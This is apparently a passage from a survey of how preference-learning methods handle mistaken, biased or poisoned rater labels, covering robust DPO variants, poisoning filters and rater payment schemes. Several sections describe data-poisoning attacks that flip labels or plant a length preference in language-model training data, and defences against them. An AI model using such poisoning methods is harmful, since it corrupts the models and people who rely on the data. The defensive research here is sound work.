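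Xu, Ye and colleagues prove that FA-DPO learns the right preferences if its flip model is correct, and that the flip model converges correctly if the preferences are already correct. Neither result covers how to begin when both are wrong. To correct a length bias, a developer would need to add a term to the flip model for which answer is longer, then use reference labels or matched pairs to separate the bias from quality, since comparisons alone cannot do so.

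### Doubting labels one at a time

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, do without a rule for which pairs raters get wrong. Their method, RW-DPO, gives each label a weight w between 0 and 1 and takes its probability to be

w p + (1 − w)(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the current model gives to the recorded choice. A weight of 1 means full trust, one half means the label carries no information, and 0 means it should be reversed. A penalty keeps the weight at 1 unless the model clearly contradicts the label. RW-DPO first trains in the ordinary way for a while, then alternates between updating the weights and retraining.

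This works if most labels teach the model the right preferences, so that the bad ones stand out. Luo and colleagues randomly flipped up to 30% of the labels in 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons, trained models on them, and compared each model's answers with those of a DPO model trained on clean labels. With 30% of the labels flipped, ordinary DPO won 34.5% of the time, Chowdhury and colleagues' loss 40.0% and RW-DPO 55.1%.

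RW-DPO was not especially good at finding the flips. At that rate, it down-weighted about 30% of them, and half of the labels it down-weighted were clean. It also won 52.8% of comparisons when there were no added flips, so part of its advantage must come from something other than removing them. Another sign of this is that RW-DPO ranked clean test pairs less accurately than ordinary DPO (61.2% against 65.3%), yet the judge, itself a reward model, scored its answers higher.

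When raters share a bias, the ordinary fit has already learned it, so the labels that stand out are the ones that contradict the bias. In the running example, the labels that stand out most would be those in which a rater chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. These labels are wrong, but discounting them makes length look like an even better guide. The next to stand out would be correct labels, in which a rater chose a short correct answer over a long wrong one. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that if errors tied to a feature pull the first fit in the wrong direction, RW-DPO stays near that fit, even when the errors are a minority.

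They also simulated label flips that fell mostly on pairs with a high value of an irrelevant feature. Each method had to recover the direction in which true preferences increase. Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, ordinary DPO and the loss from Chowdhury and colleagues each missed it by about 34 degrees, and RW-DPO missed it by 32. A fit to the true labels missed it by 9. RW-DPO's advantage was clearest at low flip rates, and at 40% no method recovered the direction.

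That simulation was an easier test than a length bias in two ways. The flips went in both directions, so they did not consistently favour the answer with more of the irrelevant feature. Every method's settings could also be tuned on clean labels for a fifth of the comparisons (400 in the smaller datasets and 1,600 in the larger). A developer with that many clean labels could test for a length bias directly.

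She could also use them to give RW-DPO a better starting point, by fitting the first model to reference labels instead of the raters' labels. That would help most with glaring errors. Luo and colleagues prove that even someone who knew the true rewards could not always tell from a single label whether it had been flipped. If a label is as likely to be flipped as not, the lowest possible error rate is

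1 / (1 + e^|g|),

where g is the true reward gap. This is 5% for a gap of 3, but 27% for a gap of 1. A length bias reverses the majority's choice only where the quality gap is smaller than b, and on those close pairs a single label gives the least evidence of a mistake.

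## What poisoning filters remove and what they leave

Defences against poisoning, like RW-DPO, depend on most labels being sound. They assume that only a small share is bad. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compare 13 ways of cleaning preference data. They treat a dataset as a mixture,

(1 − α) × reliable data + α × unreliable data,

and define cleaning as removing or correcting everything that comes from the unreliable part. An attacker who controls a few accounts produces a mixture like this. Raters who all lean towards longer answers do not, because the same bias acts on every label, including the ones that turn out correct.

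### How much corruption the theory allows

Mandal and colleagues let an attacker rewrite up to εN of N comparisons in any way, so their defence has to work against the worst possible choice. It uses trimmed maximum likelihood, which fits a reward model to the share 1 − ε of the comparisons that the model can explain best. Trying every subset would take too long, so the method alternates between two steps until the fit hardly improves:

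- Keep the (1 − ε)N comparisons whose recorded choices are most probable under the current model.
- Refit the model to those comparisons.

If the attacker may have changed the answers as well as the labels, an earlier step removes comparisons with unusual features. A reinforcement learning algorithm that tolerates corrupted data then trains the final model.

The guarantee limits how far the final model's average reward can fall below the best achievable average. If the comparisons vary enough in every feature, this shortfall grows roughly in proportion to ε. Under weaker conditions, it grows with √ε or the fourth root of ε. When ε is 1%, √ε is 10% and the fourth root is about 32%, and the shortfall is these values multiplied by constants that increase with the number of features. Collecting more labels doesn't remove this part of the shortfall.

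The strongest version of the guarantee also requires ξ ≥ 5ε, where ξ measures how much the compared items differ in the direction in which they differ least. This condition is strict. Suppose a vector of d features, with length at most 1, describes each answer. Two answers can then differ by at most 2, so their squared difference is at most 4, divided among d directions. That limits ξ to 4/d and ε to 0.8/d, which is 8% for ten features and 0.8% for a hundred. Mandal and colleagues tested their method only in a simulated grid world, not on a language model.

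A shared bias quickly exceeds these limits. In the running example, the correct answer leads by q = 1 and the length bias is b = 1.5. Even if biased and unbiased raters agreed as often as their choice probabilities allow, they would choose differently on 35% of the pairs in which the wrong answer is longer and on 19% of the others. That amounts to corrupting 27% of the labels, so the strongest guarantee would fail for any model with more than two features. The weaker guarantees would allow almost any outcome for a model with many features. Even a bias of 0.4, about the size of the length skew in Human-155k, would change about 8% of the labels.

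More basically, the guarantee assumes that, before the attack, raters chose according to the true rewards. That assumption fails if every rater was biased from the start, because the developer never had a clean dataset.

### Dropping surprising labels

A common practical filter resembles a single round of trimming. The developer fits a reward model to all the labels and, for each label, subtracts the rejected answer's reward from the chosen answer's. The labels with the smallest gaps have the highest loss, so she drops a fixed percentage of the labels, starting with the smallest gaps, and trains again. *Preference VLM* (2025) gives the usual justification, that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so a label with a low loss early in training is probably clean.

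Yeh and Li tested this filter by averaging the gaps from eight reward models. They removed or reversed between 10% and 40% of the labels and reported whichever percentage worked best. They also tried a committee of six publicly available reward models, removing a label when most of them scored the rejected answer higher. The table shows the scores a separate reward model gave to answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on each version of the data.

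| Treatment of suspect labels | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all labels | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove those with the smallest gaps | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reverse those with the smallest gaps | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Remove those the committee rejects | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |

Removing the labels with the smallest gaps helped a little on three datasets and hurt on UltraFeedback. Reversing them was usually worse than doing nothing, so many of them must have been correct or must have compared answers that were about equally good. The committee did best on all four datasets, perhaps because it uses outside evidence. But its members may have learned to favour length from their own training data, and the reward model that scored the answers may have too. The scores therefore can't show whether any of these filters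 reduced a length bias.

### What the filter does to a shared bias

Suppose the reward model has fitted the biased raters' choices exactly. Every vote for a shorter answer then has a higher loss than any vote for a longer one:

- Votes for a short wrong answer over a long correct one have a loss of 2.58 and make up 3.8% of the labels.
- Votes for a short correct answer over a long wrong one have a loss of 0.97 and make up 18.9%.
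- Votes for the longer answer have a loss of 0.47 if it is wrong and 0.08 if it is correct.

If the developer drops the most surprising 5% of all labels, she removes every vote for a short wrong answer. The other 1.2% of labels she drops are votes for short correct answers. The next table compares this result with the one for the randomly flipped labels.

| Labels | Share dropped | Correct votes when the wrong answer is longer | Correct votes when the correct answer is longer | Correct votes overall |
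|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips at 20% | None | 63.9% | 63.9% | 63.9% |
| Random flips at 20% | 5% | 67.2% | 67.2% | 67.2% |
| Random flips at 20% | 20% | 79.8% | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| Biased raters, b = 1.5 | None | 37.8% | 92.4% | 65.1% |
| Biased raters, b = 1.5 | 5% | 36.2% | 100% | 67.2% |
| Biased raters, b = 1.5 | 20% | 7.9% | 100% | 61.1% |

With random flips, dropping 5% of the labels brings the share of correct votes closer to the 73% that unbiased raters would give. Dropping 20%, the true flip rate, raises the share above 73% because the filter also removes sincere votes on close comparisons.

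Dropping 5% of the labels makes biased raters look unanimous where the correct answer is longer, so the fitted reward for the longer answer has no upper limit. Where the wrong answer is longer, the filter removes some correct dissenting votes, and the share of correct votes falls from 37.8% to 36.2%. Repeating the trimming doesn't help because it would select the same labels.

This damage is easy to miss because overall accuracy rises by about two percentage points, to 67.2%, the same as for the random flips. A developer who checked a random sample of the remaining labels would conclude that the filter had worked.

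*Preference VLM* proposes sending high-loss labels to people for review instead of dropping them. A perfect reviewer would reverse the 3.8% that are wrong and confirm the 1.2% that are right. But the reviewer would not see the votes for long wrong answers, because their loss is low, so the share of correct votes on those pairs would stay at 37.8%.

### Planted and sincere preferences for length

On each kind of pair, the filter strengthens the preference for whichever answer the fitted model favours. It can therefore reduce a shared bias on pairs where most raters are still right, but it does harm where the bias outweighs the quality gap. If the correct answer led by 3 in every pair instead of 1, raters with the same bias would choose it 82% of the time when the wrong answer was longer. Dropping the most surprising 5% of choices would raise this to 90%.

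A planted preference outweighs the quality gap much less often than a sincere bias shared by every rater. Suppose unbiased raters supply 95% of the labels and an attacker, who always votes for the longer answer, supplies the other 5%, spread evenly over the data. The attacker can reverse the majority only where fewer than 53% of the unbiased raters choose the correct answer. If every rater instead had a sincere bias of 1.5 toward longer answers, the majority would reverse wherever fewer than 82% of unbiased raters would have chosen correctly. When one answer is clearly better, planted votes therefore stand out against the honest ones, while sincere votes for the longer answer may be the majority.

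Even against planted labels, the filter has drawbacks. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) found in *RLHFPoison* that dropping high-loss labels weakened a planted preference for long answers but left the trained model giving harmful answers more often. An attacker who concentrates on one subject can also outvote the honest raters on it. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) point out in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* that a model that has fitted the attacker's labels may then have higher loss on the honest comparisons. A loss-based filter would remove those comparisons instead of the attacker's.

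### A separate correction for each label

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keep all the labels but let the model explain some of them away. Their method, R3M, gives label i its own correction δᵢ and sets

P(recorded choice) = σ(gapᵢ + δᵢ).

A large correction makes even a very surprising label probable, so the reward model no longer has to account for it. To keep corrections rare, training adds a penalty of λ|δᵢ| for each label. It then alternates between updating the rewards and setting

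δᵢ = max(0, log(1/λ − 1) − gapᵢ).

At λ = 0.9, for example, a label needs a correction only if the recorded winner's reward is more than 2.2 below the loser's. The correction caps a label's weight in the gradient at λ, however surprising the label is.

In the accompanying theorem, the squared error of the learned rewards includes a term proportional to s/n, where s of the n labels are corrupted. If s grows more slowly than n, this term shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. But the theorem uses a penalty so high that the best correction for every label is zero, so it applies equally to ordinary training. It shows that a few bad labels do little harm, without showing that the corrections help.

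The experiments are better evidence for the corrections. Bukharin and colleagues simulated raters who compared short clips of robots moving, then trained robots on the learned rewards. They scored each robot relative to one trained on the true reward, which scored 1. In one simulation, labels were noisier on close calls. At the highest noise level, the running robot HalfCheetah scored 0.79 with ordinary training and 0.89 with R3M, their correction method. Another simulation reversed the labels on the clearest comparisons. When this affected a quarter of the labels, HalfCheetah scored only 0.09 with ordinary training and 0.21 with R3M.

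The third simulation used a systematic error. Its "myopic" raters gave more weight to the end of a clip than to the beginning. With the strongest bias, the HalfCheetah score was 0.69 with ordinary training and 0.79 with R3M, so the corrections recovered about a third of the loss. However, scores also varied by about 0.1 between runs.

R3M probably helped here because its reward model couldn't represent the bias. The model assigns a reward to what the robot does at each moment, wherever that moment falls in the clip. It can't give later moments more weight, so some of the myopic raters' choices remain unlikely under the model. A language reward model, however, can easily represent a preference for length. In the running example, the raters' bias amounts to a correction of +1.5 or −1.5 on every label, and each correction would incur a penalty. The model can fit the same choices without any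 penalty by rewarding length.

R3M instead corrects votes for shorter answers, and at λ = 0.6 it corrects no others. The correct answer's learned lead goes from −0.5 to −0.56 when that answer is shorter, and from 2.5 to 2.96 when it is longer. The implied length weight rises from 1.5 to about 1.76.

Bukharin and colleagues also tested R3M on two datasets of real human labels. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and had Claude 3 Sonnet compare each model's answers with those of the instruction-tuned model it started from.

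| Training method | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 59.9% | 57.7% |
| DPO after dropping labels with small gaps | 55.1% | 62.6% |
| DPO with R3M | 64.1% | 62.1% |

R3M raised the win rate on both tasks, while the filter raised it on summaries and lowered it on dialogue. Each win rate comes from 800 prompts, with a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. R3M corrected 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. Claude disagreed with the original versions of these labels more often than with the labels R3M left unchanged, which suggests that R3M found some real mistakes, but the study did not measure length bias.

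### Planning for a limited number of flips

Yang, Xu and Lai take a different approach, which doesn't depend on finding the bad labels. They assume that an attacker has reversed at most K of them and limit the damage that any K reversals could do. For a simple class of models, reversing a label always changes its contribution to the DPO gradient by the same amount,

β × (features of the winner − features of the loser).

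The size of this change doesn't depend on which answer the label records as the winner, so an attacker can't hide a pair's importance by reversing its label. Trim-K computes the size for every pair, ranks the pairs and drops the K pairs with the largest changes. A variant, Soft-Trim-K, keeps all the pairs but gives the highest-ranked ones less weight.

Yang and colleagues bound how far the attacked training gradient can be from the clean one. The bound has one part for the flips that survive and another for the sound data the defence discards. For Trim-K, the surviving flips contribute at most K/(N − K) times the size of the largest remaining change.

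The main test used 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset based on Reddit. It used numerical summaries of the answers instead of a full language model. The table gives the KL divergence from a model trained with ordinary DPO on the original labels, measured on sets of 100 candidate answers. Lower values are better.

| Labels reversed | No defence | Trim-K | Soft-Trim-K |
|---|---|---|---|
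| 30%, all on pairs that Trim-K removes | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| 30%, at random | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.037 |
| None, but K still set to 30% | 0 | 0.018 | 0.007 |

Trim-K works very well when the flips fall on the pairs it removes. The remaining 0.018 comes from discarding those pairs, since the figure is the same without an attack. Random flips are spread over all the pairs, and neither defence changes the result much.

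A targeted attack was harder to stop. Trim-K alone left the model's parameters slightly further from the clean ones than no defence did (32.3 against 30.7). A penalty for moving away from the starting model, used alone, gave a divergence of 0.130, and adding Trim-K reduced it to 0.118.

This approach at least avoids favouring the majority, because a pair's rank doesn't depend on how anyone voted. In the running example, the two kinds of pair differ equally in quality and length, so Trim-K would remove the same share of each, and the remaining votes would still be 38% and 92% correct. The guarantee doesn't protect against the bias either, because it measures distance from the model that the original labels would have produced, and those labels contain the bias. If nobody has reversed any labels, the correct value of K is zero, and the method reduces to ordinary DPO.

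### When only some raters are biased

A defender of filtering could reply that raters differ, and that the unbiased ones might outvote the others. In the running example, most votes still favour a short correct answer as long as fewer than 65% of raters have the length bias. This limit is lower for closer pairs, and is 28% if the correct answer leads by only 0.4.

Below these limits the filter no longer favours the wrong answer, but it can still increase the reward for length. Suppose 20% of raters have the bias. The pooled votes are then 66% correct when the wrong answer is longer and 77% correct when the correct answer is longer. Dropping the most surprising 5% of labels removes only votes for short wrong answers, because those are the least common. Accuracy rises to 86% when the correct answer is longer and stays at 66% when the wrong answer is longer, which doubles the implied length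 weight from 0.27 to 0.56.

If the records include rater identities, it is better to remove raters than individual labels. The developer can estimate how much weight each rater gives to length and look for a distinct group, as she would with clusters of suspicious accounts. She can tell from the labels that two groups differ, but she needs reference labels to know which one is right.

### Filtering with trusted labels

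With a set of trusted labels, a developer can look for training labels that make the model worse at predicting the trusted ones, rather than labels to which the model gives a low probability. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) estimates this effect without retraining the model for every label. It uses an influence function, which approximates how the loss on the trusted set would change if one training label had slightly more weight. A label that would raise this loss is suspect.

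In the running example, with reference labels as the trusted set, the exact calculation marks every vote for a wrong answer as harmful and every vote for a correct one as helpful. The harmful votes all get the same score, so the developer chooses among them at random. If she drops 5% of the labels this way, the share of correct votes where the wrong answer is longer rises from 38% to about 41%. She would have to drop about 14% for correct votes to become the majority in those cases. The method works even though every rater is biased, because the reference labels come from outside the ratings.

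Results on real models are less precise. Min and colleagues took 15,000 labels from HH-RLHF and reversed 6.56% of them to favour longer answers, or 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. In the trusted pairs, the better answer was concise or free of sycophancy. They measured how often a reversed label got a higher suspicion score than an unaltered one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. Influence functions reached 80% for length and 71% for sycophancy, while other methods, including the reward model's own confidence, reached about 60%. As few as 50 trusted pairs were enough for accurate detection.

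They then applied the length test to the original labels. Reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspect labels wrong, 38 correct and 15 ties, compared with 13 wrong in a random sample of 100. The method finds mistakes, but a developer who dropped all 100 suspect labels would also lose 38 correct ones.

Detection depends heavily on the choice of trusted labels, and it fell to 62% when Min and colleagues took them from a different dataset, HelpSteer2. If the shorter answer always wins in the trusted set, sound votes for longer answers will look harmful, and the filter could replace one bias with its opposite. The developer should therefore include pairs in which the longer answer is correct as well as pairs in which it is wrong. The labels must also come from checking the answers, because another vote by similar raters would introduce the same bias into the trusted set.

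Trusted labels can also help correct bad labels rather than remove them. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use ratings of single answers, such as likes, to estimate two error rates for each answer: the chance that a good one gets a bad rating and the chance that a bad one gets a good rating. They note that noisy ratings alone generally can't determine these rates, so their method adjusts the rates until the corrected ratings match a small clean set, then uses the adjusted rates in a loss like Chowdhury and colleagues'. Because the rates can vary with the answer, they could in principle describe raters' preference for longer answers.

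With 5% of the training data as the clean set, CleanRM predicted held-out ratings better than 20 other methods on three datasets. On HelpSteer it explained 34% of the variation in the true ratings, compared with 29% for the best method without clean labels. Replacing the separate error rates with a single one reduced CleanRM's figure to 10%. However, Pan and colleagues created the errors by reversing ratings at rates that depended on another reward model's predictions, and did not test a bias that real raters share. The correction also requires the two error rates for every answer to add up to less than one, so a good answer must still be more likely to get a good rating than a bad answer of the same kind.

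## What payments and strategyproof rules change and what they leave

Noise-robust losses and poisoning filters work on labels that raters have already given, while payments and strategyproof training rules are meant to influence which labels raters give. They give raters a reason to report what they think or to think harder. A rater who sincerely believes a long, wrong answer is the better one already reports what she thinks. Thinking harder may change her mind, but only if she can find the error in the answer.

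### Training rules that make honesty pay

Kleine Buening and colleagues study raters who want to steer the trained model, and give an example in which a rater gains by misreporting. Suppose Anna cares only about detail and Ben only about safety. Answer A scores 1/2 on both. Answer B scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on safety. If both raters are honest, a developer who maximises their average reward chooses A, and each rater gets a reward of 1/2. But Anna can label as if she disliked safety as much as she likes detail. Her pretended dislike cancels Ben's preference, so B appears to have the higher average and the developer chooses it. Anna's reward rises to 3/4 and Ben's falls to zero.

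Under a strategyproof procedure, a rater never gains from such a move, whatever labels the other raters give. But Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, the worst-case average reward under any such procedure is at most 1/k of the best achievable, however many labels the developer collects. For 100 raters, that is 1%. They treat training as an election and apply the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one particular voter or choose between two options fixed in advance. Average reward can then be very low, because that voter may disagree with everyone else, or both options may be nearly worthless to everyone.

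The developer can avoid this worst case if the features of answers can vary independently, so that a model could combine any achievable length with any achievable level of correctness. For this situation the paper proposes a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates):

- Fit a separate reward function to each rater's labels and calculate its margin of error.
- For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights.
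- Choose the model that does best under the least favourable medians within the margins of error.

Medians are hard to manipulate because a rater whose weight is already above the median can't raise it by exaggerating. With d features and n labels from each rater, the most that anyone can gain by misreporting is roughly proportional to √(d/n). The model's average reward falls short of the best possible by an amount of order

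√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

The second term is small only if n is much larger than k²d. With 100 raters and ten features, each rater would have to supply far more than 100,000 labels, ignoring constants.

The method leaves a shared length bias in place because it counts raters as honest when they label by their own reward functions, even biased ones. If every rater gives length a weight of 1.5, the median weight is also 1.5. The theorem shows that when all raters have the same reward function, the shortfall disappears as labels accumulate, but the shortfall is measured by the raters' own rewards. The model therefore approaches the one that biased raters would like best. This goal is sensible for the paper's problem, where raters have different tastes and the developer wants to serve them all, but it doesn't allow for raters who are wrong about which answer serves them.

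The median helps when only a minority of raters is biased. If 20% of raters have a length weight of 1.5 and the rest have none, the average weight is 0.3 but the median is zero. If 60% are biased, the average is 0.9 and the median is 1.5, so using the median does more harm than averaging.

### Paying for consistent labels

Most paid raters probably care more about their pay than about the model, and the usual worry is that they will save effort. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a rater who labels a share η of the pairs carefully and flips a coin for the rest. The company wants a high η but can't observe it.

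It could compare her labels with an expert's, but this reveals little when the answers are close. If a careful rater and the expert would each choose answer A 60% of the time, they would agree on 52% of such pairs, while someone flipping a coin would agree with the expert on 50%. On three of the four preference datasets in the study, it would take roughly 100 to 500 checked labels to tell a fully careful rater from a less careful one, even with an ideal expert who knew exactly how the population's preferences were divided.

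Liu and colleagues therefore propose showing raters some pairs twice and paying them for consistency. The two labels match with probability

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2,

where δ allows for careful raters who change their minds. If δ is 0.1, a fully careful rater matches herself 95% of the time. The advantage over an expert depends on careful raters having stable preferences even on close pairs.

The company can pay a fixed bonus to raters whose share of matches reaches a threshold, or pay everyone in proportion to their matches. Either way it does worse than if it could observe η, because a careful rater may lose money through bad luck and will want compensation for that risk. With n repeated pairs, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for a fixed bonus and 1/n for proportional pay, which is the fastest rate any contract can achieve. Going from 100 repeats to 400 cuts the loss to about 44%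 of its original size with a bonus and to 25% with proportional pay.

This model assumes that a rater's only alternative to careful work is flipping a coin, but real raters have other options. A rater who always picks the longer answer will repeat every label, even if the developer swaps the answers' positions, and will earn the maximum payment without reading anything.

Paying raters for consistency also rewards sincere bias. In the running example, where the correct answer leads by q = 1 and the length bias is b = 1.5, unbiased raters repeat 61% of their labels and biased raters repeat 69%. At a dollar per match, a biased rater earns 69 cents a pair on average and an unbiased rater earns 61 cents. With enough repeated pairs, a bonus for reaching 65% would go to nearly every biased rater and almost no unbiased ones.

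Liu and colleagues chose repeat labelling because many preference questions have no correct answer. When a question does have one, the developer can tie pay to that answer instead.

### Paying for known answers

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies this alternative. The company mixes in "golden questions", pairs for which it already knows the better answer. It estimates a rater's care from her answers to them and pays her a bonus if the estimate is high enough.

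Adding golden questions makes this test more precise, but it helps less than ordinary statistics would suggest. If a rater's effort were fixed, the chance of a wrong verdict would fall exponentially with the number of questions. But a rater who knows the test is precise can reduce her effort until she is just above the threshold. The variance of the test's outcome then falls only as 1/√(n log n).

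The paper recommends golden questions that have clear answers and look like the other questions. To find them, the researchers pick the pairs on which a reward model is most certain. In most of the six preference datasets, the model agreed with the recorded label on more than 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by certainty.

They tested such questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person chose the safer answer in nine pairs, two of them golden, and earned a bonus worth half the base pay if they got both golden questions right. Half the participants saw golden questions that looked like the rest, and the other half saw the same two questions with an added instruction to pick a particular answer.

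| Golden questions | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, both golden questions right | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Looked like the rest | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good raters from poor ones somewhat better, though a difference of four points between such small groups could be chance. The experiment doesn't show whether the bonus made anyone more accurate, because everyone could earn it. Accuracy meant agreement with the dataset's original label, on pairs where a reward model also strongly favoured that label, so an error that participants shared with the original raters would have counted as correct.

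Choosing questions by a reward model's certainty is risky if that model has learned from biased raters. In the running example, such a model would be most certain about pairs where the correct answer is also longer. The next table shows how often a rater would get two golden questions right and earn the bonus.

| Golden questions | Unbiased raters | Biased raters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is longer | 53% | 85% |
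| Wrong answer is longer | 53% | 14% |

The company would therefore pay most of its bonuses to biased raters if it used the pairs the model was most certain about. It would catch the bias only if it deliberately included pairs where the wrong answer was longer.

Very easy questions also make the bias hard to detect. If the correct answer leads by 3, biased raters choose it 82% of the time even when it is shorter, compared with 95% for unbiased raters. On twenty such questions, biased raters would average about 16 correct answers and unbiased raters about 19. Attention checks are even easier. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study nearly always marked down answers that belonged to another prompt, though raters in the same study missed factual errors in assertive text.

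The most useful golden questions have answers that are not obvious at a glance but are certain once checked. The shorter answer shouldn't always be the correct one, or raters could earn the bonus by always picking it instead of the longer one.

### Paying for agreement

Finding the correct answers takes expert time. Peer prediction does not need them, because it pays raters according to how their reports relate to other raters' reports. In the simplest version, a rater earns a dollar when her label matches that of another rater chosen at random.

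Suppose a rater has checked two answers and knows that the shorter one is correct. If her colleagues have the length bias from the running example, her vote matches a colleague's 38% of the time if she picks the correct answer and 62% of the time if she picks the longer, wrong one. Voting honestly costs her about 24 cents on average, so paying for agreement can lead an accurate rater to copy her colleagues' mistake.

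Simple agreement pay has another weakness: raters can all click the left-hand answer and always match. Multi-task schemes prevent this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, describe one version, in which the pay for a label is

(1 if the two raters match, otherwise 0) − Σₛ Fᵢ(s) Fⱼ(s).

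Here Fᵢ(s) is how often rater i gives the label s, such as "left", on pairs that rater j hasn't judged, and Fⱼ(s) is the same for rater j. Two raters who always click "left" match every time, but their chance agreement is also 100%, so they earn nothing.

This correction doesn't protect the accurate rater. Chance agreement is 50% in the running example, so on average she now loses 12 cents if she votes for the short correct answer and gains 12 cents if she votes for the long wrong one.

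Gao and colleagues argue that the problem is more general. Raters can see an answer's length, formatting and spelling at a glance, but judging its quality takes work. If everyone in one group checks each pair and chooses the correct answer, while everyone in another group always chooses the longer one, raters in both groups always match the others in their group. Chance agreement is 50% in each group, so the scheme pays both the same. But checking takes effort, so raters are better off if they all go by length.

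The paper proves that for any scheme that calculates pay from raters' reports alone and doesn't rely on knowing how their observations are distributed, there is a situation in which every rater gains if they all report an easy observation instead of one that takes effort. As in the example, the proof uses a case where both kinds of observation follow the same distribution, so they earn the same pay but only one takes effort. The theorem doesn't establish how often raters will coordinate like this. Gao and colleagues cite three experiments in which people reported truthfully under peer prediction and one in which they settled on uninformative reports.

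Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, compared existing schemes on simulated and real peer-grading data. Under most schemes, a grader's pay did not closely follow the quality of her grading. The schemes whose payments followed quality most closely were also the easiest to exploit, although adding a statistical model of the graders sometimes improved both properties. They also describe a trial in a university course on artificial intelligence, where students who earned extra credit through a peer-prediction scheme graded quizzes more accurately than students under simpler reward schemes. Careful graders of a quiz will usually reach the same answer, which may not be true of raters comparing two long explanations.

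### Spot checks

Gao and colleagues recommend checking a random share of the labels against a trusted evaluator and paying a fixed amount for the rest. If a match with the trusted evaluator earns a dollar and careful work costs c dollars a pair, careful work is worthwhile when the share of labels checked is at least

c / (accuracy with careful work − accuracy with the shortcut).

Suppose careful work costs a rater 10 cents and makes her 90% accurate, while always choosing the longer answer makes her 50% accurate. The company then has to check 25% of her labels. Gao and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, paying raters for agreement on the unchecked labels doesn't reduce this share for any of the general-purpose schemes they examined. When the other raters all choose the longer answer, paying for agreement gives her a reason to do the same, and the spot checks have to outweigh that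 incentive as well as the cost of careful work.

Sincere bias makes spot checks less effective. If a biased rater is only 65% accurate even when she works carefully, as in the running example, the company has to check 67% of the labels to make her effort worthwhile. Below 60% accuracy, even checking every label wouldn't be enough at this rate of pay. The trusted evaluator must also not share the bias, or the checks will reward it.

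### Paying for what length doesn't explain

Spot checks are expensive, and for subjective tasks they may be impossible. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) therefore studies how to reward expertise without them. Its example is the question of which American state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, so someone who knows the answer is Maine but is paid for agreeing with others has a reason to say Florida.

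Their solution relies on an assumption about experts: someone who knows that the answer is Maine also knows that most people will say Florida. Similarly, a teacher who has read an essay carefully can guess what grade a hurried reader would give it. The scheme asks raters for these cheaper judgements along with their own and pays for information that the cheaper ones don't already provide. A rater earns

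Σₘ αₘ × I(her reports; a colleague's observation m | the colleague's cheaper observations).

I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another, and the vertical bar means "once we know". The weight αₘ is the price of each kind of observation.

In Kong and Schoenebeck's worked example, ten graders can observe an essay's length, its writing style and, with the most effort, its quality. Everyone sees the length correctly, but judgements of quality are noisy, and good essays are usually well written. A grader who observes only length and style shares 0.919 units of information with a colleague who has observed everything. Judging quality as well raises this to 0.931, so a scheme that paid equally for all shared information would pay about 1% more for that extra work. Once the colleague's observations of length and style are known, a grader who didn't judge quality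 has 0.0041 units of information about her quality judgement, and one who did has 0.0115, almost three times as much.

The amounts of information are still tiny, so the price of information about quality has to be high. The lowest workable prices are about 424 for quality, 0.56 for style and almost nothing for length. At these prices, the two graders who can judge quality with the least effort do so, and the other eight are better off doing nothing. In practice the company has to estimate the information from a limited number of reports, and the high price would multiply any error in that estimate. Raters who dislike risk would want compensation for this, as they would under Liu and colleagues' contracts.

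A simpler version of the idea works well in the running example. The developer calculates chance agreement separately for pairs with a longer left answer and pairs with a longer right answer. The table shows what raters with different habits would earn if all their colleagues had the length bias.

| Rater's habit | Matches a colleague | Average pay, chance agreement over all pairs | Average pay, chance agreement by which answer is longer |
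|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the longer answer | 77% | 27 cents | 0 cents |
| Votes sincerely, with the length bias | 69% | 19 cents | 5 cents |
| Votes sincerely, without the bias | 57% | 7 cents | 7 cents |
| Always picks the correct answer | 65% | 15 cents | 15 cents |

The new calculation moves the rater who is always correct from third place to first. Biased colleagues choose the longer answer in 77% of all pairs, so a vote for the shorter answer matches a colleague's vote 23% of the time on average. When the shorter answer is correct, the match rate rises to 38%. The rater earns 15 cents for the 15-point increase, even though most colleagues disagree. A rater who chooses the longer, wrong answer matches a colleague 62% of the time, 15 points below the 77% average, and loses 15 cents.

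To use this method, the developer has to know which surface feature misleads raters. If the developer corrects only for length, raters would still be rewarded for following a shared attraction to confident answers. Colleagues' votes must also depend partly on quality, because otherwise being accurate would not help a rater agree with them. A sincerely biased rater now earns less than an accurate one, but she still has to work out which answer is correct.

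### Whether more effort reduces bias

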